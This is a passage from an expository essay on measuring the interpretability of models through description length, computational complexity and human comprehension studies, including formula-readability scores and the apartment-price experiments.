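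| Weights sent only as precisely as necessary | 89.0 | under 67% |
| Prequential code | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The three lengths marked "over" include only the weights.)

The prequential code, in the last row, never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without a model. Both sides then train the same network on that batch, using the same program and the same random seed, and so obtain identical networks. The sender uses this network's predictions to encode the second batch, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the label costs 0.15 bits instead of 3.3. The total length is

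L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ and pᵢ is the network trained on the labels before it. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network too. On CIFAR10 this took an average of 0.9 bits per label.

The code is short when a network learns quickly from few examples. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) offers the intuition that simple models generalise better, so their errors on the next example fall sooner. Networks can memorise shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues found, but no code can compress random labels on average. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on fake labels to minimise a description length that included the information in its weights. The description length settled at the length obtained with no model, and the weights contained no information about the labels.

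The prequential length covers the network and the labels together. To estimate the network's share, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the bits the labels would have needed if the final network had been available from the start. Suppose the first 1,000 labels take 3.3 bits each, the next 3,000 take 1.5, and the last 6,000 take 0.5. The total is 10,800 bits. With the final network, all 10,000 labels would take 0.5 bits each, or 5,000 bits, so the estimate for the network is 5,800 bits.

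Blier and Ollivier argued only informally that the prequential code contains a description of the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the description length of the trained parameters is at most the prequential regret, which is the number of extra bits needed because the model predicts while it is still learning. This bound holds for a code that gives short descriptions to the parameter values that the training procedure is likely to produce from the given inputs.

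The prequential code therefore makes description length depend even more on the language, because the language includes the network's architecture and training program, which the receiver already has. Counting a formula's nodes and symbols involves no such assumption, so a network with a prequential length of 5,800 bits is not 100 times as complex as a formula of length 58. The short code also gives a person nothing readable, because the message is a list of labels and the network the receiver reconstructs has as many weights as before.

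### Compression and understanding

Chaitin held that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think this is nearly right but mistakes an effect of understanding for understanding itself. They compare two ways to shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler replaced them with three laws, which exploit regularities in how the planets move. A stenographer could instead have rewritten them in shorthand, which exploits regularities in the notation. That would save plenty of space without helping anyone predict where Venus will be next month.

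On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Such a model makes events less surprising, and what someone can predict they do not need to store. People form these models, Queloz and Beckmann propose, by minimising

L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode future data given the model, and the second is the length of the model multiplied by a weight, λ. In practice, people use past data in place of future data, and setting λ to 1 then gives ordinary minimum description length. A higher λ expresses a stronger preference for simple models, which might suit a physicist looking for a unifying law better than an ethnographer who cares about local detail. In the example with 100 points, raising λ to 2 doubles the penalty for the eight extra parameters to 53 bits, so the squared error has to fall by 52%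 instead of 31% to justify them.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people prefer short models for more reasons than limited memory. Experts need to show others quickly that they know what they are doing, and teachers need to pass on what they know. A system trained only to predict is under neither pressure, and they expect it to end up with "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. They include many deep networks here because the models are so large. This conflicts with the prequential results only if L(M) means the same thing in both. The description is short for a receiver who can retrain the network, but no one has found a short one for a person who has to remember it or teach it.

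The account is a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and the hardest case it considers is a short description that few people can read. A single operation, A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B", can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other operations of ordinary logic. In 1917 Jean Nicod used this notation to derive the whole of propositional logic from one axiom with 23 nodes, but almost nobody can see what the axiom means. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the saving is false because everyday statements become longer. "A or B", for example, becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), which has seven nodes instead of three. That is a good reason not to use the notation, but it does not explain why the axiom is hard to read. Adding definitions of "and", "or" and "not" would increase the total length by a small, fixed amount and make everyday statements as short as before, but Nicod's axiom would still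 be just as obscure.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, deal with this problem by counting the reader's work separately. They regard an explanation of a network as a breakdown into parts, together with a meaning for each part. Their compositional description length is the sum of two costs:

L = L_rep + L_int

The representation cost, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect. It depends only on the model, so a computer can minimise it. The interpretation cost, L_int, measures how hard it is to match the parts to concepts the reader has. Rewriting a model in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it reduces L_rep by at least as much as it increases L_int.

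The building's network gives an example. Its 17-node expression,

y = 4 + 2max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3max(0, x₂ − x₁)

has exactly the same outputs as

y = 4 + 2.5|x₁ − x₂| − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)

which has 14 nodes. Both use seven distinct symbols, counting all constants as one, so the second form costs 39.3 bits for its structure against 47.7 for the first. But in the first form, 2 and 3 are the energy per degree of heating and of cooling. In the second, 2.5 is the average of the two and 0.5 is half the difference between them. The shorter form is harder to connect with anything in the building.

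Gauderis and colleagues have no way to measure how much L_int increases here, because the increase depends on the reader. They prove that shortening a model always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter lengths to models that are easier to interpret, but designing such a code requires already knowing which models those are. They hope compression will help in practice because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important things an intelligent system does, but they also say that a concise description may not be easy to interpret.

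### Breaking a language model into short pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to apply short descriptions to a real network, a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each layer stores its weights in tables called matrices, and the method rewrites every matrix as a sum of simpler pieces. Each piece is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so a piece of a 768-by-768 matrix can be defined with 1,536 numbers. Each piece detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to the output.

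There are endless ways to split a matrix into such pieces. To choose among them, Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to add up to the original weights and to be needed as rarely as possible. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each word or word fragment in a text. The method then switches off the unimportant pieces, fully or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's output the most, and penalises any change.

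The damaging combinations rule out a kind of cheating in which each text in the training data gets its own piece, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is active nowhere else. Every text would then have a very short description, with a single active piece, but the pieces together would form a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the model works. Such pieces interfere with each other as soon as several are switched on together.

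The result used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another responds to words that often come before "is", such as "there" and "it". When the researchers allowed the method between half and four times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed, which suggests that the pieces reflect the network and not just the method's settings. They also got the model to complete emoticons with an "o" by changing one piece by hand, though they picked this example because so few pieces dealt with emoticons.

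The short descriptions lose some of the model's ability. With only the important pieces switched on, its average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The protection against damaging combinations was also limited. A brief search for harmful ways to switch off "unimportant" pieces found combinations that changed the output moderately, but a search 16 times as long found some that changed it drastically, so some of these pieces do matter in certain combinations.

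The full list of pieces is not clearly shorter than the network. Depending on which matrices they belong to, 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. A reader needs fewer pieces to describe one position in a text, but even 205 pieces contain at least 300,000 numbers. Instead of reading these numbers, a reader replaces each piece with a phrase such as "responds to conjunctions". The phrase is short because the reader already knows what a conjunction is, and it leaves out most of what the numbers specify.

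Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description does not always mean a simple computation. They found pieces that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input matched the piece's pattern or its opposite. Such a piece has no more numbers than one with a single job, but a reader has twice as much to understand. To discourage this, they added a penalty on pieces that matter too often, though they do not claim it is the best choice. They write that minimising the description length of the parameters in use is "merely a proxy measure" for a short account of the computation, and that they "lack a principled, general-purpose measure" of how simple a piece's computation is.

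### When fewer bits make a model easier to understand

The seven-node bell curve, Nicod's axiom and the 14-node building formula are each shorter than an equivalent that is easier to read. The differences in length are small in these cases, but even a very large saving doesn't reliably make something easier to understand. Suppose a standard random number generator, starting from the seed 7, sets all the weights in a network with a million of them. A few lines of code reproduce the network exactly, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with the 32 million bits its weights take up. But a reader can't tell from those lines what the network will output for a given input without running it. A reader also can't tell from a program's length how long it will run.

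Long descriptions can also be easy to use. If a courier's prices for 2,000 destinations follow no pattern, the price list may take 20,000 bits or more, and no formula will shorten it. Anyone can still find the price of a parcel to Lisbon in seconds, but they cannot remember the whole list or summarise it without losing some of the prices.

If a model's shortest description is 20,000 bits long in a language made up of things the reader knows, no complete account of it in that language can be shorter, so a one-line formula offered as an explanation must leave something out. It is hard to prove how long the shortest description of any particular network is, because nobody can compute it. A short description in a familiar language can be read in full, but whether a given reader would understand it depends on what the symbols mean to them.

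## Checking how much computation a short description hides

A reader may know what every symbol in a short formula means and still not know what the formula does, because working that out takes a long calculation. Description length doesn't measure that calculation, so a model with a short description can still be hard to reason about.

### A short rule with unpredictable results

The logistic map is a rule that turns a number between 0 and 1 into another:

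x′ = 4x(1 − x)

Ecologists have used rules of this form as a rough model of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of its largest possible size. The expression 4x(1 − x) has seven nodes, and anyone with a calculator can apply it. Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. The next five give 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219, 0.5854 and 0.9708.

Suppose the true starting value was 0.200001, an error of one millionth:

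| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.200001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1487 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.0107 | 0.0068 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.031 | 0.789 |

On average, a small error doubles at each step. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, an error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps.

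There happens to be a formula for the value after n steps:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

This is the one-parameter function that can fit any data, with τ set to 1. Each step moves the binary point one place, so after 20 steps the result depends on digits too small for a measurement accurate to one millionth to determine.

Such formulas exist for only a few multipliers besides 4. Without one, a person can substitute the rule into itself, but the expression roughly doubles in size each time. It has 19 nodes for two steps, 6,139 for 10 and more than six million for 20.

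Changing the 4 to a 2 leaves the number of nodes the same but makes the rule easy to predict. Starting from 0.2, the new rule gives 0.32, 0.4352, 0.4916 and 0.4999, and it settles at 0.5 from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. Counting nodes or bits therefore doesn't usefully distinguish the two rules.

How hard the original rule is to predict also depends on the question. Nobody can give its value at step 1,000 from a starting value known to six digits. But for almost every starting value, the value spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third above 0.75 and a third in between, which can be proved without computing any steps.

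### Laws that give only a rate of change

Many scientific laws are differential equations, which relate the state of a system to how fast it is changing. Suppose the heating in a building fails when it is 20 degrees inside and 5 degrees outside. If T is the indoor temperature and t is the time in hours, the law might be

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5)

The law gives the rate of cooling at each temperature, so finding the temperature at a given time means solving an equation. Here the solution is a short formula, T = 5 + 15e^(−0.1t), which gives a building temperature of about 10.5 degrees after ten hours.

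The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a system that is only slightly longer, a simplified model of air circulating as it is warmed from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

No comparable formula gives x, y and z at a later time. A computer has to calculate the three rates, use them to move the state forward by a tiny time step, and repeat this thousands of times. As with the logistic map, two almost identical starting states soon diverge. Someone who discovers such a law in data has a short description of the system, but still has to compute how it behaves over time.

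### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, proposed logical depth as a measure of the computation behind an object. It is roughly the time needed to produce the object from its shortest description. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett calls an object logically deep if it contains internal evidence that a long computation produced it.

For simplicity, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) measures an object's depth roughly, by the running time of the shortest program that produces it. This measure is flawed because the shortest program might take a century when another, only three bits longer, takes a second. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces how Bennett revised the definition to allow for programs that are nearly the shortest. His blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with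 s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits.

Bennett treats each program as a possible explanation of how the object came about, and the s bits as ad hoc assumptions. If s is 100, every program that produces the object in less than time d contains at least 100 bits that a shorter program would not need.

A record of a million coin tosses has a high Kolmogorov complexity but is shallow, because the shortest program that produces it essentially just prints it. A million zeros are shallow too, since a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of π might be deep, though nobody has proved it. They look random, and a short program can compute them, but no known short program does so quickly.

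Depth measures a model's readability no better than length does. A network with randomly generated weights is shallow because a short, fast program can generate them, but this doesn't make the network easier to read. Depth measures the computation needed to produce an object, which may be very different from the computation needed to use it.

### A network trained by playing against itself

DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero has a short description that hides a huge amount of computation. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice on strategy. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.

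Training started with random weights. The system played both sides of each game, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations before each move. Silver and colleagues then adjusted the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the choices the search had favoured, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. The improved network guided the search in later games. Training took 700,000 of these adjustments, each using 4,096 positions, and 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. The trained system lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time.

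The game rules, the training code and the random seed together form a short program for the final weights, as long as the calculations run in a fixed order so that training can be repeated exactly. The weights therefore have a low Kolmogorov complexity for their size. But someone who reads the program learns how the network was trained, not how it plays. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered each of the 12 most common human openings and played them often during training. They learned this by counting openings in its games, since nobody could have learned it by reading the code.

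*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents AlphaZero as a puzzle for theories of information, because a small deterministic program leads to megabytes of information in the weights. The paper explains this by measuring information for an observer with limited computing time. The weights contain a great deal of information that someone who cannot repeat the training could not get from the program.

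The paper also tests simple rules that colour a row of cells using two colours. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three colours can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and eight bits are enough to specify any of them. Rule 15 produces little information by the paper's measure, rule 30 produces a lot that looks random, and rule 54 produces a mixture of randomness and structure.

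*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) takes a more favourable view of short descriptions. It suggests that a network has a strong form of explainability if there is a short algorithm for it and a fixed procedure that turns the algorithm into the network. This is convincing if the procedure translates the algorithm so that each step corresponds to something the network does. But if the procedure can include weeks of training, AlphaZero would count as explainable because its training code is short, even though that code does not explain any of its moves.

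Nobody knows whether AlphaZero's weights are deep in Bennett's sense, because a faster program of nearly the same length might produce them. Either way, DeepMind has already done the computation that produced the weights. Running the trained network takes little computation by comparison, and AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions a second. It remains difficult to answer questions about many inputs at once, such as whether any small change to a position would reverse the network's evaluation.

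### Asking three questions about a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions like this. All the models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

Suppose a bank gives an applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for having repaid an earlier loan and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. This is a linear classifier, a weighted sum compared with a threshold. An applicant with a job and a repaid loan, but no home or guarantor, has 5 points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues' three main questions would be:

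- What is the smallest change that flips the decision? One change is enough, because without the job the applicant has only 2 points.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest of the applicant's answers that guarantee the decision whatever the others are? It is the job and the repaid loan together. Neither is enough alone.
- If some answers are fixed, how many ways of completing the rest lead to approval? With a steady job, seven of the eight combinations of the other answers do.

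Checking every combination of four two-valued inputs is easy, because there are only 16. With 60 inputs, a computer checking a million combinations a second would take over 36,000 years, so it needs a shortcut.

For a linear classifier, a program can resolve the first two questions quickly if it ranks the applicant's answers by how much they support the decision. To find the smallest change, it flips the strongest answers first until the decision changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it holds the strongest answers fixed, one by one, until the rest can no longer alter the decision. Ranking does not solve the counting problem, because many combinations of weights can reach the threshold.

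For a decision tree, a program can find the smallest change by working up from the end points and recording the fewest flips needed below each question. It can count completions similarly. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because an applicant's path through the tree may include irrelevant questions. For example, a tree might ask about employment first, then ask about past defaults whatever the answer, and reject anyone who has defaulted. The path of an employed applicant who has defaulted has two conditions, but the default alone is enough to reject them.

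Barceló and colleagues proved the following results, which also include the task of checking a sufficient reason that someone has proposed:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

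(The first column also covers a more general kind of tree whose branches can rejoin. For the first two questions, the table classifies the yes-or-no version, such as "is there a change of at most k inputs that flips the decision?")

A question is in P if some method always answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a coNP-complete question, one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a method that always proves a yes quickly. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder still. For a network's smallest sufficient reason, even checking a proposed answer is coNP-complete. #P-complete questions require counting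 the solutions, which is widely believed to be harder than answering any of the others.

Networks are never easier than the other two types in this table, which supports the common view that they are harder to interpret. But neither of the two simpler types is easier than the other on every question. Decision trees are harder than linear classifiers when the task is to find the smallest sufficient reason, while linear classifiers are harder when the task is to count exactly, where they fall in the same complexity class as networks. However, a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear classifier, or calculate it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers like the bank's. For networks, the count stays hard even with small whole-number weights.

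Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six. The result applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it depends on a standard type of assumption about complexity classes.

Later work has extended the comparison to other questions and models. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) examines how many inputs could change without altering the decision, as in "you would have been refused even if you had owned a home and had a guarantor". Finding the largest such change is in P for trees and linear classifiers and NP-complete for networks, the same pattern as for the smallest change. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Limiting an ensemble to a few decision trees makes several kinds of explanation efficient to compute,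 but limiting it to a few linear models does not, so an ensemble of a few simple models can still be hard to explain.

### What worst-case results leave open

These classes describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with model size, so a question that is hard for networks in general can still be easy for a particular network. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only about a million possible inputs, and a computer can answer every question in the table by checking them all.

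Larger networks may also be easier to analyse than the worst case. To prove that counting is hard for networks, Barceló and colleagues showed how to turn any logical formula into a network. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it works as "and". A network built this way can be as hard to analyse as the hardest formula. Training on loan records might never produce such a network, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would. The researchers list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and call for work on which features of a model make questions about it hard to answer in practice. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) does this for decision trees and lists of rules, and finds that some explanations are prohibitively hard to compute while others can be computed efficiently under the right conditions.

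A question in P can also take far too long for a person to answer by hand. In a decision tree with a million end points, a computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that flips the decision. A person looking at one end point per second would need more than 11 days without a break just to look at them all.

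## Testing whether people understand the model

A computer can count a model's parameters, nodes, bits and processing steps, but those counts don't show whether anyone understands the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues argue that only people's behaviour can show this. In their view, researchers can change a property of the model, such as the number of inputs, and measure what people can then do with it, but they cannot set or measure interpretability directly.

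### Designing a test

A comprehension test needs readers, a task, a baseline and a time limit.

Test participants should resemble the people who will use the model. A heating engineer and a tenant may get very different results with the same formula for a building's energy use. The model's developers are a poor choice because their evaluations are prone to confirmation bias, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems.

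Some researchers try to design tests in which prior knowledge doesn't help. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues gave people rules about what an alien likes and asked them to make recommendations for it. Participants knew nothing else about the alien's preferences, so they could answer correctly only by using the rules or by guessing. But such a test also leaves out the knowledge that makes a formula meaningful to an engineer.

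The task determines which kind of understanding the test measures. With the building's formula, energy use is 4 units a day, plus 2 for every degree of heating and 3 for every degree of cooling. If the thermostat is at 20, a test could ask:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | It is 5 degrees outside. What is the energy use? | 34 |
| Check an output | Is 34 correct for 5 degrees outside? | Yes |
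| Predict the effect of a change | What if it warms up to 10 degrees outside? | It falls to 24 |
| Describe behaviour over a range | At what outdoor temperature is energy use lowest? | 20 degrees |
| Spot an error | Would you trust the answer 34 if the windows were open all day? | No, because the formula ignores windows |

Lage and colleagues used versions of the first three tasks. Predicting an output tests simulatability, and describing how the output changes as one input varies over a range can test decomposability. To spot an error, a reader needs knowledge of buildings that is not in the formula.

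A baseline is the score people would get without understanding the model. With four options per question, guessing gets 25% correct on average. If a group scores 60% and its members guess whenever they don't know, they know the answers to only about 47% of the questions. Another baseline is the score of a group that sees the model's predictions but not the model. Comparing the two groups shows how much reading the model improves scores.

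Without a time limit, anyone patient enough to do a long calculation would pass. But if the limit is too short, the test mostly measures reading speed or memory.

Asking people which model they find easier to understand measures their preference rather than their performance. Dembinsky and colleagues call testing with people the gold standard for judging whether explanations help, but report that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and people's cultural background. An explanation can also seem plausible without correctly describing how the model works.

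### A score for how readable a formula is

The largest of these tests to use formulas is the survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, by Marco Virgolin and colleagues. They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each, one on simulatability and one on decomposability, with four options per question. Each of the 334 respondents answered four questions of each kind, which gave 2,672 answers.

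One question asked for the output of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost −1, so the answer is −41. Another asked how 5√sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. The function is bounded, but it is undefined when x is positive, because the sine is then negative and negative numbers have no real square root.

Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They grouped formulas with similar structure, multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence, and fitted a formula to the results:

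score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions

Size is the number of nodes. Non-arithmetic operations, such as sines, roots and powers, are those other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A consecutive composition is one of these applied directly to another, as in sin(cos x). A higher score means a more readable formula.

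| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Compositions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of eight variables | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72.6 |
| sin(cos x) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |
| Bell curve, short form: 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 64.9 |
| Bell curve, textbook form: e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 63.0 |

The sum has five times as many nodes as sin(cos x) but a better score. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9, while applying a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine acts directly on another non-arithmetic operation. By this score, a sine nested in that way reduces readability about as much as nine or ten extra variables in a sum.

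The score is too imprecise to rank formulas with similar scores. Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to only 73 groups of answers. On groups left out of the fitting, it explained about 55% of the variation (R² = 0.545) and had a mean error of 26%. The gap of 6.4 points between the sum and sin(cos x) is much smaller than that error. The survey's formulas also had at most four different variables, so it did not test a sum of eight.

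The score depends on both correctness and confidence, so it is not the percentage of correct answers. If 90% of answers are correct and the average confidence is 2/3, the score is 60, the same as for 60% correct answers given with full confidence. A formula would score zero if everyone answered correctly but with no confidence.

The random formulas had no subject matter, so the score cannot reflect what a reader knows about a subject. The short form of the bell curve scores slightly better than the more familiar textbook form. The researchers reached respondents through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and these respondents were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people.

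Virgolin and colleagues then used the score instead of size in a symbolic regression program and compared the results on 13 datasets. With the score, the program tended to find longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations. Among the more accurate formulas from each search, those found with the score predicted new data better on most datasets. The researchers considered these formulas "arguably more interpretable", but they judged this themselves from examples and did not run another survey.

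### Remembering formulas

Earlier, Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, had tested memory instead. They showed 20 people with graduate-level education an expression for ten seconds, then asked them to write it down and to rate how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). They analysed 25 expressions, including these:

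| Expression | Size | Correct, out of 20 | Median difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(t) + log(u) | 5 | 20 | 0.225 |
| e^√log(t²) | 5 | 19 | 0.25 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 12 | 0.375 |
| (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 1 | 0.75 |

(Icke and Rosenberg count size slightly differently and do not count the exponent in t² as a node.)

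People rated expressions up to size 7 as easy, with median ratings of 0.3 or less. Size alone explained 79% of the variation in the median ratings, but expressions of the same size still got different ratings. Structure matters too. Of the two expressions of size 11, one repeats a familiar pattern, and six times as many people remembered it correctly. Icke and Rosenberg concluded that long and deeply nested expressions are harder, and that expressions made of a few compact blocks are easier.

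The choice of task matters a lot. Nearly everyone remembered the nested expression e^√log(t²), while almost nobody remembered the weighted sum at the bottom of the table. But Virgolin and colleagues' score ranks the sum higher, at about 71 compared with about 49 for the nested expression.

Which ranking is right depends on what the reader needs to do. The sum is hard to remember because its five coefficients follow no pattern, but anyone looking at it can see that raising x by 1 raises the output by 0.3. The nested expression is a short chain of familiar symbols, but many people who could copy it perfectly might not notice that it is undefined for every t between −1 and 1. The logarithm is negative there, or undefined at t = 0, so it has no real square root. Most people who use a model can look at it whenever they like, so the memory test is less relevant to them.

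In this study, the correlation between an expression's median difficulty rating and how often people got it wrong was 0.94. But both measures came from the same brief exposure, and people who had just struggled to remember an expression had good reason to call it difficult.

### Choosing between formulas

If readability depends on the reader, a program could try to learn each reader's preferences. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tested such a system in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024). While the system searches for formulas, it repeatedly shows the user two of them, and the user picks the more interpretable one. A neural network learns from these choices and steers the search toward formulas it predicts the user will prefer.

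Forty-two computer science and engineering students used the system on two datasets, one about house prices and one about heating buildings. They then compared formulas from their personalised search with about equally accurate formulas from searches that used either size or Virgolin and colleagues' score. They did not know which search had produced each formula. On average, they preferred the formulas that were not personalised.

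Nadizar and colleagues suspect that the system had too little to learn from. Students answered only about 50 comparisons in each ten-minute search, and the network was still often wrong about which formula they would choose. In an earlier study of a similar system, users answered about 100 comparisons and tended to prefer the personalised formulas. That system also gave the network only four features of each formula, so the network had less to learn. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence against personalisation in general. Neither result shows which formulas people understood better, because participants in the final comparison said only which they preferred.

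*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), a more recent study, also measured people's preferences, but for solutions to combinatorial problems, which involve finding the best arrangement among many. An exploratory study with 73 people found a significant link between a solution's complexity and how interpretable people considered it. The researchers then recruited new participants for a confirmatory study to guard against a chance result. They also used webcams to track where participants looked, which shows what people pay attention to but not whether they understand it.

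People can also find an explanation of a formula convincing without understanding the formula. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), for example, uses a language model to label formulas found by symbolic regression. In data on Titanic passengers, the search found tan(−0.607 − tan(x)), where x is the passenger's age. The paper calls the nested tangents "deeply opaque", then presents the language model's label, about a steep change in rescue priority with age, as a leap in interpretability.

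But the label describes the formula only loosely. If age is in years, tan(x) repeats about every 3.14 years, so the formula treats passengers aged 20 and 42, seven repeats apart, almost identically. Rescue priority on a sinking ship is very unlikely to have followed that pattern. Asking readers for the formula's output at several ages, rather than whether they liked the label, would reveal whether the label had helped them.

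### Using a simple model to estimate prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a simple, visible model improves people's decisions. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients.

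Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two models also gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, because the researchers gave them the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area and chose apartments for which their rounded predictions matched. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

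People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. The groups' average errors differed by as much as $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. This is good evidence that a short, visible formula is easier to simulate. But an eight-input linear model is also tiny by machine learning standards, and people who could see all eight coefficients did worse on average than the other groups, including the two that could not see any coefficients.

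Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. For the first ten apartments, which were fairly typical, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by accepting its predictions. But people who saw the simple model's coefficients departed from its predictions about as much as people who used the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. The first group reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so asking only about confidence would have suggested a benefit here that did not appear in people's decisions.

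The most surprising results came from the last two apartments, which were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted $1.5 million, which was much too high. People who could see the coefficients could have spotted the problem, since the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. Yet they stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who could not. Those who saw the two-input model's coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

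The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and a tenth of the original prices, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were similar, except that the difference in stated confidence was no longer significant.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward its prediction:

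weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. Again, people did not follow the simple visible model significantly more than the hidden eight-input one. But this time, people who could see the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

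Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction, so those who could simulate the model well were looking at a number that was too high. The coefficients may also have distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. In the third experiment, participants had already considered each apartment on its own.

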